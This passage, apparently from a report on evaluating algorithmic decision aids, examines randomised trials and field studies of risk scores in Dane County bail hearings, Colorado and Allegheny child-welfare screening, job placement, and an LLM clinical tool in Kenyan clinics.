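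From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not influence them, so this worked much like tossing a coin. The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year, whom the researchers followed for 12 months.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
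|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Got a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Re-arrest for any new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score slightly changed who had to pay bail, but not how many people had to. Imai and colleagues found hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but only 400 of the 1,891 people studied were women.

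*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results for all 30 months, with two years of follow-up. Among people who scored 5 for re-arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But showing judges the score made no significant difference to re-arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

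Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at separating people by risk, since those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low ones. Bail may also do very little. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave well if they had to pay bail but not if they got a signature bond. If the score led judges to require bail from an extra 10% of people, and 5% of those people responded to it, re-arrests would fall by only half a percentage point. A tool that could identify who responds to bail might do more, but the Public Safety Assessment ranks people by risk, not by how they would respond to bail.

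The score may have had a benefit that these outcomes do not measure. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), who gave early results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when judges saw the score. Courts often adopt such tools to make decisions less arbitrary, and a county might value more consistent bail decisions even if re-arrests did not fall. But more uniform decisions are fairer only if there are good reasons to treat people with the same score alike.

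### Measuring mistakes when outcomes are missing

Similar re-arrest rates do not show whether judges made better decisions. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to offend, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended without it. The second mistake cannot be identified in any single case because, as described earlier, no one observes what that person would have done without bail.

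Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get around this by using the random assignment. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or unnecessary bail. So if one share rises, the other must fall by the same amount:

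change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

Correct releases are visible in court records. In Imai and colleagues' data, the share of people who got a signature bond and avoided re-arrest was 52.4% when the judge did not see the score and 53.1% when the judge did. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although its rate in either group is unknown. Mistaken releases also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%, so judges who saw the score made about 1.7 fewer mistakes of either kind per 100 people.

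That difference could easily be due to chance. A simple comparison of these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 fewer mistakes per 100 people to about 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant effect. It would be safer to say that these first-year data show no clear improvement in judges' decisions than to conclude, as they do, that the score does not improve them.

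The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. That may not be quite true, because the recommendation also covered how closely officials should supervise a person after release. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect a judge's decisions in other cases, but judges, like clinicians, may apply what they learn from a tool to cases without it.

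### The score without the judge

No one in the trial had their bail set by the score alone, but the researchers know what it recommended for everyone. Replacing the judge with the score would have changed only the decisions on which they disagreed. In the group whose judges did not see the score, judges gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended bail, and set bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond.

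The outcomes of the 195 are known. Suppose the police re-arrested 60 of them. Following the score would have avoided those 60 mistaken releases but required unnecessary bail from the other 135, a net increase of 75 mistakes. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the score would have avoided 89 unnecessary bail decisions and made 14 fewer mistakes than the judge overall, but if all would have offended, it would have made 164 more.

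The answer also depends on how bad each mistake is. If unnecessary bail counts twice as much as a mistaken release, the judge does better in this example even on the assumption most favourable to the score. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the evidence on re-arrest for any crime clearly favours the judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), puts that threshold at 0.35 for violent crime.

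The measure behind the score's poor result for violent crime favours whoever requires less bail. Only about one person in 20 was re-arrested for violence, so nearly all bail is unnecessary by this standard, and the score recommended it for 36% of people while judges required it for 25%. If requiring bail unnecessarily and failing to require it when needed count as equal mistakes, never requiring bail would almost certainly beat both the judges and the score. The comparison therefore reflects the county's harsh formula more than how well the score ranks people. The bail simulations described earlier avoided this problem by having the algorithm jail as many people as the judges did. Dane County could similarly change its formula to recommend bail less often without changing the scores.

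The researchers also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between bail and a signature bond. It chose bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. However, the judges had information that Llama 3 did not, such as a police officer's account of the incident. The result is also weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

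### A child-welfare score in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county with a tool similar to the Allegheny one. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers discussed new reports of abuse or neglect and chose about 30% of the families to investigate.

For a random half of families, a team member could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, and the tool displayed the household's highest score most prominently. The score estimated the child's risk of removal from home within two years. It summarised family records that workers could already look up and did not include the new allegation. The scale was easy to misread because a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, while a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

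The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Families kept their original assignment if someone reported them again, so the trial could measure the effect of having the tool for months rather than for a single decision. The trial measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the social workers did not control.

Among the 3,431 children reported in the first year, those in the comparison group later averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.06, or 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 51%. Visits for cancer and COVID-19, used as placebo tests, did not change. Diagnoses of maltreatment hardly changed either, but they were too rare to be informative.

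Teams with the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, and no more of those with high scores. But they chose better in other ways, since the children they investigated had more injuries and other signs of harm, and the children they did not investigate came to less harm later.

Grimon and Mills think that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left the teams freer to concentrate on the new allegation. The meeting notes support this, because teams with the score wrote more about what the caller had reported, about every child in the family and about which adult had custody. The explanation is plausible, but the discussions did not become significantly shorter, and notes are an imperfect record of what people considered.

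The size of the effect is harder to explain. The number of investigations did not change, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that investigators behaved differently, so the benefit must have come from investigating different children. Suppose the score led teams to investigate an extra 5% of children and to leave out another 5% whom they would otherwise have investigated. Even if nobody in the second group came to harm as a result, the first group would have to avoid an average of 1.2 injury visits per child, almost six times the comparison group's average number of visits, to produce the overall reduction of 0.06.

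Such a benefit is possible if the teams found a few children who were being hurt repeatedly. The score reduced the number of children with the most extreme hospital records by about 20, but a result that depends on so few children could also be partly luck. After registering their plan, the researchers chose to focus on the first year's children, because the county made the scores available for everyone when the trial ended, which left less time to follow the later children. They got similar results when they included all the children. The tool's lead developer also co-led the research programme that supported the trial. Another team should repeat the trial elsewhere before other agencies count on a 29% reduction.

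The findings on race are encouraging but need the same caution, because records identified only about 170 children in the trial as Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, but with it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children.

The Colorado trial found nearly the opposite of the one in Dane County, where decisions moved towards the score but outcomes did not improve. These trials suggest that the number of recommendations staff follow, which agencies often track, is a poor measure of whether a tool helps. Grimon and Mills also warn against requiring an investigation for every child above a certain score, because teams with the tool were good at recognising high-scoring children who would come to little harm.

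### Advising and job placement

In both trials, the score was the only difference between the two groups. Many organisations, however, introduce a score and a new service together. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Few education programmes achieve that much, and random assignment makes it likely the programme caused the gain. But the programme combined predictions about students with advising, so the trial cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

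Two invented sets of graduation rates would both produce the 7-point gain:

| | Predictions add little | Predictions are essential |
|---|---|---|
| Usual advising | 50% | 50% |
| New advising without predictions | 56% | 50% |
| New advising with predictions | 57% | 57% |

A trial that compares only the first and last rows cannot distinguish these cases. The middle row requires a third group of students, who get the same amount of advising but from staff who choose whom to see without a model, perhaps by looking at grades. The score's effect is the difference between the last two rows.

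Detecting a 1-point contribution from the predictions would take about 49 times as many students as detecting the 7-point gain. A university choosing between buying software and hiring more advisers needs to know how much the predictions contribute, though one that plans to copy the whole programme may not.

The job-placement pilot mentioned earlier, a Swiss trial that Behncke and colleagues reported in 2009, had the opposite problem. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see the tool's suggested programme for each jobseeker, but according to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. If people benefit only when a caseworker follows a recommendation, then roughly:

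effect of access = share of decisions the tool changes × average benefit of those changes

If better placements raised a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, but the tool changed only 5% of placements, access to it would raise employment by half a percentage point. Few trials could detect an effect that small. The Swiss pilot is therefore good evidence that offering caseworkers this tool was not enough, but it barely tested whether the recommendations were any good. To test them, researchers could randomly assign willing jobseekers to either the tool's choice of programme or the caseworker's.

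### Would the results hold elsewhere?

Each of the court and child-welfare trials covered a single county. The Colorado county is richer than average and 92% white, and it investigates 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Its workers decide in teams and helped to design the tool. A hotline worker who decides alone and had no part in the design might use the same score very differently.

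Dane County was also unusual because, according to Greiner and colleagues, it introduced several other reforms before and during the trial, including faster hearings and more text message reminders about court dates. These applied to both groups, so they do not bias the comparison. But the reminders may already have prevented many of the missed court dates that better bail decisions could have, leaving less room for the score to help. Griffin and colleagues are running trials of the same assessment in other places, which should show whether the lack of effect was specific to Dane County.

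Staff may also behave differently because they know they are in a trial. Workers in Colorado could see when a score was missing and might have looked through a family's records more carefully in those cases, which would make the score look less useful. They might also have put more effort into cases with a score because the tool was new. Grimon and Mills found that the effect did not change noticeably over the 17 months, which is some evidence against a novelty effect.

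A tool can also affect people outside the group that gets it. If an agency has a fixed number of investigators, better decisions about one group could leave fewer visits for the other. Grimon and Mills checked whether comparison children fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores, and found no sign of it. The problem is harder in job placement, where a tool may help one jobseeker get a vacancy that another would have filled. Researchers would then record a success even though total employment had not changed. They can detect this by giving the tool to whole towns and comparing them with towns without it, but that requires many more offices.

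### Is it fair to randomise?

In Dane County, people with a re-arrest score of 5 were 13 percentage points more likely to have to pay bail if their case number ended in an even digit. In Colorado, if the estimated effect is right, the score would have prevented roughly 100 injury visits in the comparison group. The Dane County trial exposed people to a tool that may not have helped them, while the Colorado trial withheld one that may have protected children. Defendants and families reported to a hotline cannot take their cases elsewhere.

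The main reply is that nobody knew in advance which group would be better off. A county that adopts a score without a trial also exposes people to it without asking them, except that it exposes everyone and may never find out whether the score helps. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, James Greiner, one of the Dane County researchers, argues that judges and lawyers should rely more on randomised trials and less on anecdote and personal experience, as medicine learned to do. The case for a trial is strongest when staff can overrule the tool, as they could in both counties, and when there are too few resources to help everyone. It is weaker when the tool makes binding decisions. It also weakens once there is good evidence that one group is being harmed, so a trial needs a rule for stopping early.

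This justification also depends on the agency using the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The final results, which showed no benefit, came out four years later. The county could have continued to randomise until then, or stopped using the score while it waited.

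## Field observation: how staff use the scores

A trial that finds no benefit may not show why. Staff may have misread the tool, followed it when it was wrong, or ignored it, as caseworkers largely did in the Swiss job-placement trial that Liu and colleagues cite. Researchers can find out which happened by watching staff work, interviewing them and reading the software's logs.

Sometimes the advice never reaches the person who needs it. In 2020 Google researchers described how clinics in Thailand used the company's software for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Clinic lighting was often poor, and the system rejected many of the resulting photographs as unusable, which could mean an extra journey for the patient to see a specialist. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

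An accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose a system rejects 20 of every 100 photographs and grades 72 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if the rejected photographs don't count, but only 72% of patients get a correct answer. Newer cameras and models may have made rejections rarer since 2020, but a clinic can only find out by trying the system in its own rooms.

### What a hotline worker sees

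Researchers have watched few decision-support systems as closely as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A hotline worker questions the caller, looks up records, and then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The score comes without an explanation. The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

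For some families, the software also sets a default decision. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the worker sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

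Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine hotline workers and four supervisors about how they used the tool. Staff often relied on what they had learned by phone. For example, separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. Workers who recognised such a dispute gave the score less weight. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, whom the tool had not taken into account.

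These are plausible corrections, but the researchers did not follow the families to find out whether staff were right.

The county had told workers little about the model because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. So workers experimented. They bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Many believed that adding people to a report raised the score, which is broadly true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model treats additional children as a sign of lower risk. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

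Several workers also objected that the tool predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years, when they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, since nobody else can remove children.

### Pressure to agree

Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the tool's mandatory recommendations. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had overridden too many in certain months. Each override also required a written explanation. Some admitted that they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

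Others said that the score never affected them, which was not always true. One worker told the researchers that it had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same worker change a recommendation from not investigating to investigating after seeing a high score that was still too low to make an investigation mandatory. They would not have learned this from interviews alone. But they observed only 21 screening decisions made with the tool, and people may behave differently when someone is watching.

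The county's monitoring had a more basic problem. Staff can ignore a good score (disuse), follow a bad one (over-reliance) or correct a bad one, and an agreement rate mixes these together:

agreement rate = share of scores that are good × rate of following good scores + share that are bad × rate of following bad scores

Suppose a tool recommends the right decision for 80 of 100 families and the wrong one for 20. Three invented offices all agree with it 80 times:

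| | Good scores followed | Bad scores followed | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Office B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Office C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

Office A corrects all of the tool's mistakes, while Office C corrects none and adds 20 of its own. A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these two offices apart. Pressing all three offices to agree with the tool more often would make Office A's decisions worse. The rate also includes cases where workers would have made the same decision without the tool.

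### When the scores were wrong

Researchers can separate correction from over-reliance only if they know which scores were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County made this possible. After the tool went live in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model scored some families using incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores, compared them with those that workers had seen, and found that most of the errors were small.

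At the time, a high enough predicted risk of removal triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They seemed better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

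The outcomes of the investigations suggest that these decisions were sensible. Investigators, who had not seen the scores, opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The 57% figure does not mean that staff relied too heavily on the tool in more than half of the wrongly marked cases. They investigated about 45% of all reports, and many of the wrongly marked families probably still had fairly high correct scores. Nobody knows how many of them staff would have investigated if the tool had displayed the correct score.

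The results also don't prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score but read the same records the model was supposed to use would also tend to agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one. De-Arteaga and colleagues do have evidence that workers did not simply ignore the tool. After its introduction, staff investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before, while the share of all reports they investigated hardly changed.

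However, staff investigated these high-risk reports at about the same rate even when the fault had made the displayed score much too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise, the rate should have been lower in those cases. Perhaps the tool's introduction led workers to read the records more carefully, or perhaps there were too few such cases to detect a difference.

This fault was also easier to correct than some other kinds of mistake. The right information was available in the county's records, and workers had learned to make decisions from those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. That question was more pressing by the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, when at least four of the nine hotline workers had never done the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study also provides little evidence on whether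 staff can spot a correctly calculated score that is wrong about a particular family.

### Advice that goes unused

Hotline workers in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that mid-range scores, from about 10 to 14, were hard to use. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Douglas County, Colorado, based on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those between. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, although the researchers found no principled opposition to such tools.

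A worker who sets aside a score close to the average in favour of the caller's account may be using the score correctly, because such a score barely changes the odds that a child is in danger. Ignoring an extreme score is more worrying.

Transcripts are better evidence than interviews because they record what people said while deciding, not what they remembered or chose to report later. But transcripts can miss an effect that nobody mentions. A caseworker might see a high score, say nothing about it and ask more questions about the allegation. That would fit Grimon and Mills's explanation of their trial results in another Colorado county.

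*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports usage logs from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain, for July to September 2024, when clinicians had an earlier version of the AI tool than the one tested in the trials. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%). Use rose over the three months but still varied between clinics. In September, clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2.

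These numbers show that many consultations went ahead without the tool, but not that patients were worse off as a result. A clinician treating a simple cold may not have needed advice. The logs also record a consultation as "used" whether the clinician followed the advice, rejected it or barely read it. The gap between clinics is more informative, since patients at Kangemi seem unlikely to have needed the tool twice as often.

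To explain such patterns, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined eight months of logs with interviews and other data from 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers and 10 clinic managers. Combining these sources can reveal reasons that logs alone cannot, but some of the researchers worked for Penda, which may have made staff less willing to criticise the tool. Management probably matters a great deal, given the later gains from coaching at Penda.

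### The county's position

In its 2024 review of the research, Allegheny County's Department of Human Services concludes that its tool has improved screening decisions and reduced racial disparities. The department treats the study of the faulty scores as evidence that staff find the tool helpful without relying on it too much. It accepts that workers understood little about how the tool calculates scores. It plans better training and feedback on overrides, and may introduce separate scores for different outcomes.

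The county also argues that decisions were poor before the tool, because staff investigated almost half of the reports the model would have scored as lowest-risk and turned away one in four of those it would have scored as highest-risk. But these figures show that staff decisions often differed from the model's estimates, and what the caller said may have justified some of those differences.

The evidence on race is stronger. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared reports made before and after the tool's introduction. Beforehand, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. The effects were concentrated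 among high-risk reports, for which the software usually selects an investigation by default. The default may therefore have influenced decisions more than the score itself, which would fit with workers' descriptions of the score as a minor influence.

Two of the three researchers were on the team that built the tool. The three also found fewer mistaken decisions for both Black and white children, but they judged mistakes by later removals. Unlike the hospital injuries used earlier to check the score, removals depend on the agency's own actions.

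GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because it credits the workers with reducing the tool's disparities. But it compared workers using the tool with a hypothetical system in which the tool decided alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. Both findings can be true if staff and the tool together treat families more evenly than either would alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended the tool to work without people, so their comparison is more relevant to whether the county should keep it.

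In January 2023, the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was interested in the tool, and that critics were concerned it could automate discrimination because its data came largely from poor people.

The county still appears to be using the tool in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it in the present tense and states that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts removal by a court, so the page presents a proxy for harm as harm itself. In its 2024 review, nearly eight years after hotline workers began using the score, the county listed an evaluation of the tool's effect on child safety among its future tasks.
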